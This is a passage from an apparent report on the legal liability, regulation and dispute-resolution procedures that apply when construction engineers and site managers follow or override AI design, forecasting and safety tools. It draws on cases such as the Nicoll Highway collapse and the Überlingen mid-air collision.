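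The usual position is that engineers who can't check a tool should not use it. APEGA, Alberta's regulator, takes this position in *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) for anyone without the training or experience to understand the tool's risks and whether its results are valid. Engineers and Geoscientists BC goes further for projects with safety or environmental risks, saying engineers should not rely on an output unless they understand the reasoning behind it.

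For a structural design, the reply is convincing. The engineer can fall back on conventional analysis, and she shouldn't be sealing beam designs if she doesn't know enough to check the software's. Even here, understanding the software's reasoning may be the wrong test, because an engineer can verify a surrogate model's design with a full analysis. PEGNL requires independent review when a tool's logic is hidden, which fits that case better.

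The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires licensees to be able to reproduce an AI output without any AI program. An engineer can do this for the calculations behind a chosen floor, but nobody could reproduce by hand a forecast from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of schedules. Applying this rule to every forecast would exclude tools that might be more accurate than the planner. A more practical test for the planner is how accurate the tool's past forecasts were on similar jobs.

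The reply also depends on the engineer being free to refuse. She may not know that a familiar program now includes AI, and a junior engineer may not feel able to reject a tool that her employer has already bought. This is why it matters that some of the rules also bind firms. PEGNL requires firms to approve and audit tools and to train their staff, and RICS requires them to define each person's role and responsibilities. Neither sets a minimum number of hours for checking.

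These rules mostly do not cover software developers. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure, but its policy position is not law. APEGA already requires licensed professionals who create AI products in their practice to validate them. Unlicensed developers have no such duty, so if a flaw in the training data leads to a bad design, APEGA can discipline the engineer who relied on the AI but not the developer who caused the flaw.

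## Legal liability and blame

A licensing board can discipline an engineer for careless work even if it harmed nobody, whereas a compensation claim starts with a loss. In construction, who pays for that loss often depends as much on the contracts as on who made the mistake.

### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's work fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the loss. The standard of care is the level of skill and care the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession, so an engineer whose beam fails is not negligent if a competent engineer with the same information could reasonably have specified the same beam.

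Courts rely heavily on other professionals to explain what was reasonable. Under the English case of *Bolam* (1957), a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would have done the same. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the peers' practice must have a logical basis. So even if most firms issued AI-generated beam designs without checking them, an engineer who did the same could still be negligent.

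The American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that an engineer could be negligent for not using AI. Two barges sank in a storm, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court held the tug owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. This argument would be hard to make for AI schedule forecasts today, since the published tests don't show that they beat a planner's. Courts also tend to give customary practice more weight when the defendant is a professional.

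### If the professional followed wrong advice

Suppose the software made ten of the 500 members in the earlier frame too weak, the engineer sealed the design after a quick look, and one of the ten failed. The Construction Index warns that "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court. It cites no case, but the warning is probably right, because software can't owe a duty of care. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

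Relying on software isn't automatically negligent either. A court would ask what checks a reasonable engineer would have made, and whether those checks would have prevented the failure. The second point can be hard to prove. Suppose a reasonable engineer would have checked 50 members at random. That check would have had only a 10 percent chance of including the member that failed, and a claimant normally has to show that the check would more likely than not have prevented the failure. But it would have had a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten weak members. If finding one error would have led a reasonable engineer to recheck the whole frame, the claimant should win this point. These odds don't matter if the failed member was a main column that any engineer would have checked first.

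Useful evidence would include the inputs, the supplier's warnings about the software's limits and the engineer's own calculations. An expert might also want to rerun the inputs, which requires the same version of the software. In England, the owner of a newly built home that is unfit to live in can sue up to 15 years after completion, and few programs stay unchanged for that long.

No reported judgment appears to have decided whether a construction professional was negligent in following or overriding AI. The closest precedent may be *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), in which a contractor used an international standard to design the foundations of an offshore wind farm. One equation in the standard overstated the strength of a key connection by a factor of about ten. The connections began to fail, and repairs cost €26.25 million.

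The trial judge rejected the claim that the contractor had been negligent, but the UK Supreme Court still held it liable because its contract also promised that the design would give the foundations a 20-year life. An engineer who reasonably relied on faulty software could likewise defeat a negligence claim but be liable under a similar contract. Her argument that she took reasonable care would be weaker than the contractor's, because many specialists had reviewed the standard the contractor relied on, and nobody may have reviewed the software's answer.

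### If the professional overrode correct advice

If the site manager in the slab example removed the props two days before the software recommended and the slab cracked, overriding the advice would not be negligent in itself. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable manager would have waited, and that the slab would not have cracked if the site manager had done so.

If the manager had test results showing the concrete was strong enough, the decision may have been reasonable even though it was wrong. If the only reason was that another crew needed the space, the warning is powerful evidence against the manager, because it shows the manager knew about the danger. A reason written down at the time and the system's record of false alarms would both help the defence. Ignoring a warning from a system that is usually right is much harder to justify than ignoring one from the detector in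 the earlier example, whose alarms were false nine times out of ten.

Overriding an AI recommendation often leaves more evidence than accepting it. The software may log the warning, the time and who dismissed it, while accepting bad advice may leave only a signature. The Construction Index reports that American buyers were horrified when a European standard required data loggers on mobile cranes, because opponents in court might obtain a machine's complete history. Keeping no records is also risky. In *Thomas Barnes*, the contractor lost its claim for rebuilding a wall because nobody could prove who had caused the error.

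### How a loss moves between companies

A company that has suffered only a financial loss often can't sue another company for negligence unless the two have a contract, although the rules vary by country and US state. Repair and delay costs therefore tend to pass along the chain of contracts. The owner claims from the designer or main contractor, which then tries to recover the money from a subcontractor or software supplier. Each contract may cap how much the next company has to pay.

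Suppose a design tool makes an error, the designer misses it and repairs cost £2 million. The designer's contract caps its liability at £1 million. Its insurance covers the claim except for the first £50,000, and the software supplier's terms cap its own liability at one year's fees of £40,000. If every claim succeeds and the insurer keeps what it recovers from the supplier, the loss ends up like this:

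| | Share of the £2 million loss |
|---|---|
| Owner | £1,000,000 |
| Designer's insurer | £910,000 |
| Designer | £50,000 |
| Software supplier | £40,000 |

The supplier pays 2 percent of the loss, although the original error came from its software. If the designer's insurance policy excludes AI, the designer pays £960,000.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability. British professional policies often exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care, such as the promised 20-year life in the wind farm case, so a firm that took reasonable care could still be held liable and find that its insurance does not pay.

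According to a legal article on Mondaq, technology suppliers are adept at limiting their liability through contract terms that contractors often overlook. In its example, a driverless hauler hits a worker because of a sensor fault, and the worker sues the contractor and the owner. The manufacturer replies that the contractor failed to keep people and vehicles apart, and its disclaimers leave the contractor and the owner with no one to recover their losses from. The worker never agreed to the disclaimers, so they don't normally prevent him from suing the manufacturer directly.

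According to Mondaq, the American Institute of Architects' standard contract forms, which are widely used in the United States, have no provisions on liability for AI or autonomous equipment. Liability therefore depends on general clauses about construction methods, site safety and defective work. These clauses often make the contractor responsible for its own methods, but if the owner insisted on a particular scheduling tool, the two could dispute whose method it was.

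Mondaq recommends new clauses that require each party to disclose its AI tools, assign responsibility for software failures and wrong inputs, and preserve the logs. It also suggests raising suppliers' liability caps to reflect what a failure could cost the project. Another proposed clause states that AI output only supplements human judgement. This discourages unchecked use, but it also lets the supplier argue that any bad outcome was the reviewer's fault. An engineer who accepts such a clause should make sure her fee covers the time to review.

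### An employer's duties on site

US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The National Law Review explains that an employer can't hand this duty to a supplier or an algorithm, and that the US safety regulator, OSHA, has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. The article is about factories, but the duty also applies to building sites. The article adds that a camera that detects someone entering a danger zone can supplement a physical guard but can't replace it.

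OSHA's construction rules require frequent inspections by a "competent person", someone who can identify hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. A camera may identify hazards, but it has no authority to move a crew. An ignored alert could also hurt the employer in an enforcement case, because it is evidence that the employer knew about the hazard. Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation and can't sue their own employer for negligence, so they have a reason to sue other companies on the site or the maker of a machine.

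In Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require the principal contractor to plan, manage and monitor the construction phase. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks where they reasonably can, and contractors must manage the work of the people under their control. Buying a safety system does not transfer any of these duties to the software supplier.

British safety law often requires whatever is "reasonably practicable", a stricter test than the cost comparison in the earlier alarm example. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a precaution has counted as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that disproportion. In that example, ignoring one alarm had an expected cost of about £4,360 and stopping work cost £20,000. The courts have set no fixed ratio, so nearly five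 to one might or might not be grossly disproportionate. But a check cost only £200, so an employer who neither checked nor stopped would have almost no defence.

### Construction tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Regulators enforce the Act, and it does not set compensation, but a breach could become evidence in a later claim.

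These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting these duties unless its design changes significantly.

The EU's examples suggest the following positions for construction tools:

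| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Structural design or schedule forecasting | Not high-risk |
| Allocating work based on a worker's past behaviour | High-risk |
| Camera that flags missing helmets | Disputed |
| Detecting heavy objects on a weak bridge | High-risk |
| Predicting when a bridge needs maintenance | Not high-risk |
| Automatic braking on a site machine | Can be high-risk, with requirements to come under machinery law |

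Building design is missing from the high-risk list even though an error could kill hundreds of people. Samsami points out the same gap for software that assesses the condition of bridges, but her statement that the list does not cover bridges is slightly too broad. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples include a system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, because it helps to prevent a collapse. They exclude predictive maintenance when it is only one of several precautions.

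Systems that manage workers are more clearly covered. The European Commission gives the example of a scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality and acceptance of shifts, then assigns the best shifts to the highest-ranked. Software that chose a crew for the next concrete pour in the same way would probably be high-risk too, but software that forecast that the crew would finish late, without assessing any individual, would not.

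Safety cameras are disputed because the same rule has been read in two ways. Samsami treats the site safety tool in her example as high-risk, while Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidance as excluding health and safety monitoring from that category. The answer probably depends on how the data is used. There is a good case for excluding a camera that alerts a supervisor to a missing helmet and keeps no record of the worker, but the case is much weaker if the same alerts feed into a score that affects the worker's pay. Tools that infer a driver's fatigue raise a more urgent question, because the Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. Samsami notes that it is unresolved whether fatigue detection qualifies for the medical and safety exception.

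The 2026 amendment exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent ones to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide to "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

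Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, which doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. The article also sets no minimum time for each decision. A supervisor with a stop button and 545 alarms to answer can override the system but may not have time to do so well. Samsami argues that a firm should state its review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output, so that an auditor can test whether the oversight is real.

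Article 14 of the AI Act won't apply to most design and forecasting tools. An engineer's right to reject a floor design comes from her contract and professional duties, not from the AI Act.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will matter more to injured workers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

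Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. In some cases they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, for instance if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A contract can't exclude or cap this liability to the injured person.

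Suppose an excavator's collision warning fails because of a software defect, and the site manager has also let people walk too close to the machine. An injured worker can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the contractor. If the warning worked and the manager overrode it, there may be no defect, in which case the worker would have to claim from the contractor instead.

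The directive does little for companies because it compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. A contractor with a cracked slab or a late project would still depend on its contract with the supplier. The Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, so national law still governs claims that someone used AI carelessly.

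### How people assign blame

Because there are no court judgments on this in construction, experiments about doctors are the best available evidence of how jurors might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from AI. The advice was either standard or unusual, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every version.

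When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect the doctor in the same way. An engineer who accepts software's recommendation of an ordinary, code-compliant design would probably be judged favourably both for following the advice and for following customary practice. An engineer who rejects a recommendation for an unusual design and chooses an ordinary one may get less credit for caution than she expects.

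Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a case closer to a missed safety warning. A total of 1,334 people read about a radiologist who failed to see either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient who sued:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
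| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms were false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist drew more blame after disagreeing with correct AI. Agreeing with mistaken AI reduced the blame little, if at all, since the differences between the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra blame in the third row may be reasonable, because if software could find the bleed, a careful radiologist probably could have too.

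The last row matters most for site managers. Learning about false alarms removed the extra blame completely in the brain bleed case, but the reduction in the lung cancer case was small and could be due to chance. Still, a contractor that measures its system's false-alarm rate may be able to explain an override to people who would otherwise see only an ignored warning.

Participants in both experiments read short summaries and decided alone. A construction dispute may last for weeks, with experts on each side, and a judge or arbitrator often decides it instead of a jury. The direction of these results is therefore more useful than the percentages.

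Construction professionals also expect people to answer for the software's errors. Azie and Meng (2025), in *The Ethical Compass of the Machine*, interviewed 12 people, including five project managers and three AI developers, and all of them insisted on human oversight. One compliance officer refused to let a machine make safety decisions alone. The interviews covered what people thought should happen, so they don't show whether a manager who kept the final decision would get a fair share of the blame.

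### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a manager working with an AI system often gets too much of the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. People blame the person closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

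One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, though the panel had misled them. A site camera's screen could similarly mislead a supervisor by showing no alerts when the camera is blocked.

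Experiments support part of Elish's claim. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, that one received more blame, whether human or machine. When both did, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. A human's mistake therefore seems to draw blame away from the machine, but people don't simply blame the nearest human.

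After the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash, the driver and the company faced different kinds of blame. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. This outcome fits Elish's argument, although the driver had real control and failed to watch the road. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management, and the company settled with Herzberg's family.

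The party that pays for the damage is usually not the one that faces criminal blame. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so a site manager who wrongly dismisses a warning is unlikely to pay for the damage personally, but could still lose their job or be prosecuted. In the £2 million example, most of the loss falls on the owner and an insurer, neither of whom was involved in the mistake. The supplier's £40,000 does fit Elish's description.

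Elish's idea also fits some roles better than others. An engineer of record can refuse to seal a design, choose another method or demand more time, so holding the engineer responsible is often fair. A supervisor facing hundreds of alarms may have had no say over the system, its sensitivity or the number of staff. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

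### Whether liability favours deference or override

In the radiology experiment, overriding correct AI advice attracted more blame than following wrong advice. The correct advice was also the cautious advice, so the result suggests that professionals should defer to AI when it is more cautious than they are, but they have an incentive to override it when it is less cautious.

Liability gives an engineer a reason to override software that recommends a lighter beam than she would choose, even when the software is right. If she follows the recommendation and the beam fails, she has to explain why she abandoned her own judgement. If she overrides it, the client pays for extra steel and will probably never know whether it was necessary. An owner can sue over a wastefully heavy design, but waste is much harder to prove than a collapse.

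Fear of blame can push a manager to act on an AI safety warning. Stopping work loses some time, but a manager who continues may have to explain after an accident why work went on despite a logged warning. Delay forecasts create a similar pressure if the contract requires early notice, because passing on a false warning is usually easier to defend than concealing a correct one.

Liability mostly pushes professionals towards the more cautious option, whether the software or the professional proposed it. On safety, that will often be the right choice. In design, this caution could cancel much of the benefit of a tool that saves material, because the engineer bears the risk of a lighter beam while the client keeps the saving.

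## Procedures for settling a disagreement

A firm can decide in advance what steps to follow when someone disagrees with the software. Otherwise, the result may depend on who is more senior or more worried about blame. The support for most of these steps comes from reasoning, accident inquiries and other industries, with very little from trials on construction projects.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

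A planner writes down her own estimate and the reason for it before opening the software's forecast. A rough note is enough, such as "about 110 days, probably between 95 and 130, because the north end is wet". If the forecast is 140 days, she knows she disagrees with it. Without the note, she might think 140 sounds about right and never notice that she would have said 110.

*The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for Britain's Design Council, describes a research team that used AI to summarise interviews. The project's sponsor saw the AI summary separately from the researchers' own analysis, and experienced researchers who disagreed with the summary came across as defensive. The team then changed the order so that people reached their own conclusions before the AI produced its summary. The paper gives no measure of whether the conclusions improved.

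Reminding people to be careful may not be enough. Ramalingam and colleagues also summarise an interface design experiment that tested six ways to interrupt people's deference to AI, including confidence scores and reflective questions. Over half the participants still followed the AI when it was wrong, and asking them to think more critically made them slower and less effective. The summary doesn't mention a test of writing an answer down first, so that might or might not work better.

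A written estimate can also make people stubborn. Experiments described earlier found that confident people take less advice, and a planner who has put 110 days in writing may feel obliged to defend it. Writing a range instead of a single number probably helps. Designing a whole structure twice would cost too much, but an engineer can quickly estimate the depth of the main beams and the largest column load.

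### Finding the source of the disagreement

Asking early whether a dispute comes from a wrong input, a missing fact, an unfamiliar case or different priorities saves time. Otherwise, two people can argue about a design for an hour before they notice that one is worried about the soil and the other about the cost. Comparing the inputs with the drawings is a sensible first step because it takes only minutes. If the inputs are right, the engineer can list what the model leaves out and ask the supplier about the model's training data. A dispute about priorities should go to the client.

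The warehouse study described earlier gives this some support, because packing became faster once the instructions accounted for workers switching to larger boxes. But packers make the same choice thousands of times, while an engineer may face a particular disagreement only once. She may also stop looking when she finds an explanation that suits her, as the planner with the permit might.

### A reviewer who doesn't know whose answer is whose

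If the source of the disagreement remains unclear, a second engineer can compare the two proposals without knowing which came from the software. Someone else removes the labels and gives the engineer both proposals in the same format, along with the drawings and raw data.

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the engineer and the tool disagreed on 26, and the tool was right on 18 of those. Suppose the reviewer decides all 26. If he is right 80 percent of the time, like the engineer, and his errors are independent of the engineer's and the tool's, he will be right on about 21. If he knows which answers came from the tool and always defers to it, he will be right on 18, and the firm will have paid for a review that did no better than the tool alone.

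The benefit shrinks if everyone works from the same incomplete drawing. It can also be hard to hide a design's origin, since software may choose a layout that no person would draw. The labels are also of some use, because a reviewer who knows that a language model wrote a calculation can look for the mistakes such models often make. The reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the labels, then check again afterwards.

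Blind review needs a reviewer as skilled as the people who disagree, and a small firm may have to hire one from outside. There is little direct evidence on how well blind review works for engineering designs.

### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

A firm can't send every disagreement to a director. It can decide who settles each one by asking how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily someone could reverse it:

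| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | The person doing the work decides, such as which room to paint first | The project manager decides after a short check, such as where to leave an opening in a non-structural wall |
| **Serious harm** | A qualified person decides while the area stays closed, such as whether to reopen a walkway under a scaffold | The responsible engineer decides after an independent check, such as whether to remove a prop |

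While they wait for a decision, people should avoid any action that would rule out either option. For example, they should leave a prop in place for now, because if they remove it, the wall may move before anyone can put it back. The person deciding also needs a deadline, because crews will stop asking questions if a manager leaves them unanswered for a week.

*The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (Magnus, Teh and Lau, 2004) recommended this type of escalation after a fatal excavation collapse in Singapore. Senior managers would decide whether to suspend or stop work when measurements passed agreed levels, and they would need enough experience to decide well. Experience matters because escalation only moves the decision to someone else. Senior managers on that project had already received a serious technical warning and taken no action.

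### The observational method

Ground engineers can settle some disagreements in advance. They can't see all the soil behind a wall, so they agree what to measure during construction and what to do about each possible reading. Ralph Peck, an American expert on soil mechanics, set out this observational method in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969).

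Suppose the designer of a basement expects its temporary wall to move 15 mm as the crew digs. Before work starts, the designer and contractor agree on these responses:

| Wall movement | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 mm | Continue, and measure daily |
| 15 to 25 mm | Measure twice a day; the designer reviews the readings before the crew digs deeper |
| 25 to 35 mm | Stop digging and fit the extra props stored on site |
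| Over 35 mm | Everyone leaves the excavation |

The limits at 15, 25 and 35 mm are trigger levels. If the wall's movement reaches 27 mm, the team does not have to keep a crane idle while it debates whether that is worrying, because it settled the question months earlier.

A trigger level must also leave enough time for the response. If the wall could move 2 mm a day and fitting the extra props takes three days, the wall could move another 6 mm before the props are ready. The crew must therefore start before the wall has moved 29 mm to finish before it reaches 35 mm, so the 25 mm trigger leaves a margin of only 4 mm.

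Peck's method requires a design that the team can change during construction and a plan for every unfavourable situation the readings might reveal. The readings must be reliable, show what matters and reach people in time to act. He also warned about progressive failure, in which one part fails and overloads the next, because a structure can then collapse faster than anyone can respond. Engineers can use the method when something unexpected happens. They can also plan it from the start to avoid overdesign, as ICE's *What is the observational method?* explains.

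The method can settle a disagreement with software without first establishing which prediction is right. If the software predicts 12 mm of movement and the engineer fears 30 mm, the team can agree what to do if movement reaches 20 mm, then start work. A similar rule could work for a schedule, with the contractor bringing in a second crew if the fourth floor isn't finished by 1 June. The method won't work for a slender column that could buckle without warning.

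### Nicoll Highway

In 2004, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) was building an underground railway beside the Nicoll Highway. Its contractor, Nishimatsu-Lum Chang Joint Venture, was digging a trench that would be 33 metres deep, the country's deepest excavation in marine clay. Concrete walls held back the ground on both sides, and steel struts ran between them. On 20 April, when the trench was about 30 metres deep, the walls caved in. Four people died, and part of the highway fell into the hole.

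The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) reports that the designers' computer model overestimated the strength of the soil, so the walls were too weak. The struts pushed against horizontal steel beams called walers. It also reports that errors in the design and construction of this support system made it about 50 percent weaker than it should have been.

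Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, traces the modelling error to how the designers entered the strength of the clay. The program offered two methods, and they used the one its manual recommended, which roughly halved the predicted wall movement for this project. A university professor pointed out the mistake about three months before the collapse, but the designers defended their method with a faulty interpretation of early measurements taken nearby. LTA's senior technical staff also stressed how serious the problem was.

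When the wall's movement exceeded the project's alarm level, the team raised the level, and later raised it again. They justified each change with a back analysis, which adjusts a model's inputs until its results match the instrument readings. They lowered the soil strength in the model until the model reproduced the wall's largest movement, but it still didn't match the way the wall was bending.

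The new calculations also disagreed with the measured forces in the struts. A strut behaves like a very stiff spring, so the force in it should rise as the walls move closer together. Endicott shows that the walls at one level kept converging during April while the force in the strut fell. Weaker soil would have increased that force. A back analysis that included the force readings would have exposed a problem with the struts.

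According to the Singapore Government summary, all the experts agreed that the second back analysis should have led to work being stopped in that area. The committee called a back analysis "a treacherous contrivance" when it is used to justify continuing work.

The limits on the struts had a different fault. They triggered a warning only if the force was too high. Within an hour of being fitted, a strut on the ninth level held only 20 percent of the load the crew should have put into it, and no alarm sounded. On the morning of the collapse, staff saw walers buckling. The site engineer checked the computer monitoring, found the strut forces below the alarm levels and was reassured. Workers tried for hours to strengthen the steel before the order to evacuate came.

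The strut readings weren't fully reliable either. Magnus and colleagues report that some readings from a specialist subcontractor later proved wrong, and Tunnels and Tunnelling treats the changes in force as more informative than the values. But the last measurement of the wall showed more than 400 mm of movement, and people on site could see and hear the steel failing, so they had enough reason to stop without accurate strut readings.

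The people who could have stopped work had reasons to continue. Endicott describes an attempt to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date. LTA also owned the project, supervised it and ran its building control unit, and one person was both project director and the engineer responsible for supervision. The committee advised LTA to consider appointing someone from outside to supervise.

Raising a trigger level can be justified, since the original prediction may have been too pessimistic. The Nicoll Highway collapse suggests three conditions for doing it safely: work should stop while engineers recalculate, the new calculation should match the readings from every relevant instrument, and someone who gains nothing from continuing the work should approve the change. A single collapse can't show how often these conditions would prevent another one.

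### Überlingen

Some disagreements leave no time for calculations. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and can instruct pilots to climb or descend.

An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did so within seven seconds, according to Learmount, an aviation journalist. They then received an instruction to climb from the automatic system. *View of the events (last minute)*, by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), records one crew member saying "It says 'climb'" and another saying "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction, and they kept descending. The Boeing's pilots had received an instruction to descend from their own system and followed it. The two aircraft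 collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The automatic systems had coordinated their instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. If both crews had obeyed them, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's plan might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The situation was dangerous because one crew followed the system while the other followed the controller.

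The investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic control service and found the procedures for using the warning system ambiguous. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow the system's instruction immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else. The only exception is when following the system's instruction would endanger the aircraft. SKYbrary's *ACAS* gives the same wording from the international procedures.

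A fixed rule suits this situation for several reasons. The instruction usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The system's data is also faster and more accurate than the controller's radar, according to FlightGlobal. Each crew also needs to know what the other will do, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm.

The rule applies only once the system has issued an instruction. Until then, pilots must obey the controller, even if they can see another aircraft on their display. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who wrongly turned or changed height on their own. Pilots also do not always follow the rule when it does apply. In a later case reported by Learmount, a Boeing 767 pilot climbed on a controller's instruction although the system had told him to descend. His aircraft missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically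 and half a kilometre horizontally.

### Fixed rules on a building site

Two tower cranes with overlapping arcs come closest to the aircraft case. If an anti-collision system stops one crane to let the other pass, an operator who overrides it could swing into space the other operator believes is clear. A gas alarm in a tunnel also suits a fixed rule, because the crew may have little time and can't see the gas. They should leave first and discuss the reading outside.

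An engineer choosing a floor design has time to check it, and no other machine needs an instant response. The same is true of most schedule forecasts.

On site, it is usually safer to follow whoever wants to stop work than to follow the software. At Nicoll Highway, a rule of always following the monitoring would have kept people in the trench, because the strut readings were below their alarm levels while the steel was visibly buckling. A stop rule needs an exception, like the one for pilots, for cases when stopping would be dangerous, such as partway through a crane lift. It also needs an alarm accurate enough that crews keep obeying it.

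### A log of overrides and outcomes

For each override, the firm records the recommendation, the software version, the person's first judgement, the decision and the reason. It also records what evidence would show whether the override was right and when someone will check. Without that date, no one will ever record an outcome for most entries. The firm should log a random sample of accepted recommendations too, since otherwise it will learn nothing about bad advice that people followed.

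A small log gives only a rough measure of accuracy. If 18 of 30 overrides with known outcomes turn out to be right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. The entries may still show a pattern. If 12 of those 18 involved groundwater, the firm can identify groundwater as a problem to fix without statistical analysis.

The Nicoll Highway collapse provides some evidence for keeping such records. Walers had buckled in another part of the trench two months earlier, and the contractor changed the connection by adding pieces of steel channel. In later laboratory tests, the revised connection had only about half the capacity it needed. Magnus and colleagues saw a need for a "defect register" that would record what caused earlier faults and whether the repairs had worked, because the project team had applied the same remedies at the collapse site without allowing for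 different walls and soil.

Logs work best where outcomes are known quickly. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers whose employer uses software to score online advertisements. The scores sometimes conflicted with the designers' judgement, and a company like that can soon check an advertisement's performance by counting clicks. A contractor can rarely check a decision about a beam so quickly. Lawyers can also use a log as evidence, so people may write vague reasons or leave entries out.

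### A disagreement over a prop

The following example uses invented figures. A contractor is digging a basement, and steel props 12 metres long hold its opposite walls apart. The designer expected one prop, P7, to carry 600 kilonewtons, but its sensor shows 150. The monitoring software infers that the soil is pushing less than expected and recommends removing P7 today so that the crew can start building a wall there.

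The site engineer objects. That morning, before opening the software, she wrote that P7 should stay until the new concrete floor was strong enough to support the walls, probably in six days.

The temporary works designer decides whether prop P7 can come out. A temporary works coordinator, a role Magnus and colleagues recommended, makes sure the checks happen. Nobody may remove a prop without the coordinator's written permit. The site engineer can block removal until the designer answers. The project manager can ask for a quick answer but can't approve the removal.

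Until the disagreement is settled, prop P7 stays in place and the crew works in another area. Nobody digs deeper or stores heavy materials beside the walls. The team takes readings every hour, and everyone leaves if the force in either neighbouring prop passes 800 kilonewtons. The designer must answer by the end of the day.

**What they check.** The force in P7 should rise by about 300 kilonewtons for every millimetre that the walls move together. A surveyor measures the walls with a separate instrument and finds that they are 2 mm closer than when the crew fitted the prop:

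300 × 2 = 600 kilonewtons

The sensor shows a quarter of that. Cold weather could explain some of the difference, because an unrestrained 12-metre steel prop shortens by about 1.4 mm when it cools by 10°C. The team therefore waits until the steel is as warm as it was when the crew fitted it, but the reading is still 150.

The site engineer then inspects the ends of P7 and finds that some steel packing has come loose, leaving a gap that the walls had to close before they could press on the prop. The neighbouring props are each carrying 750 kilonewtons instead of the 600 the designer expected. P7 has stopped carrying its share of the load, and the soil isn't pushing any less. The software had no information about the packing or the distance between the walls.

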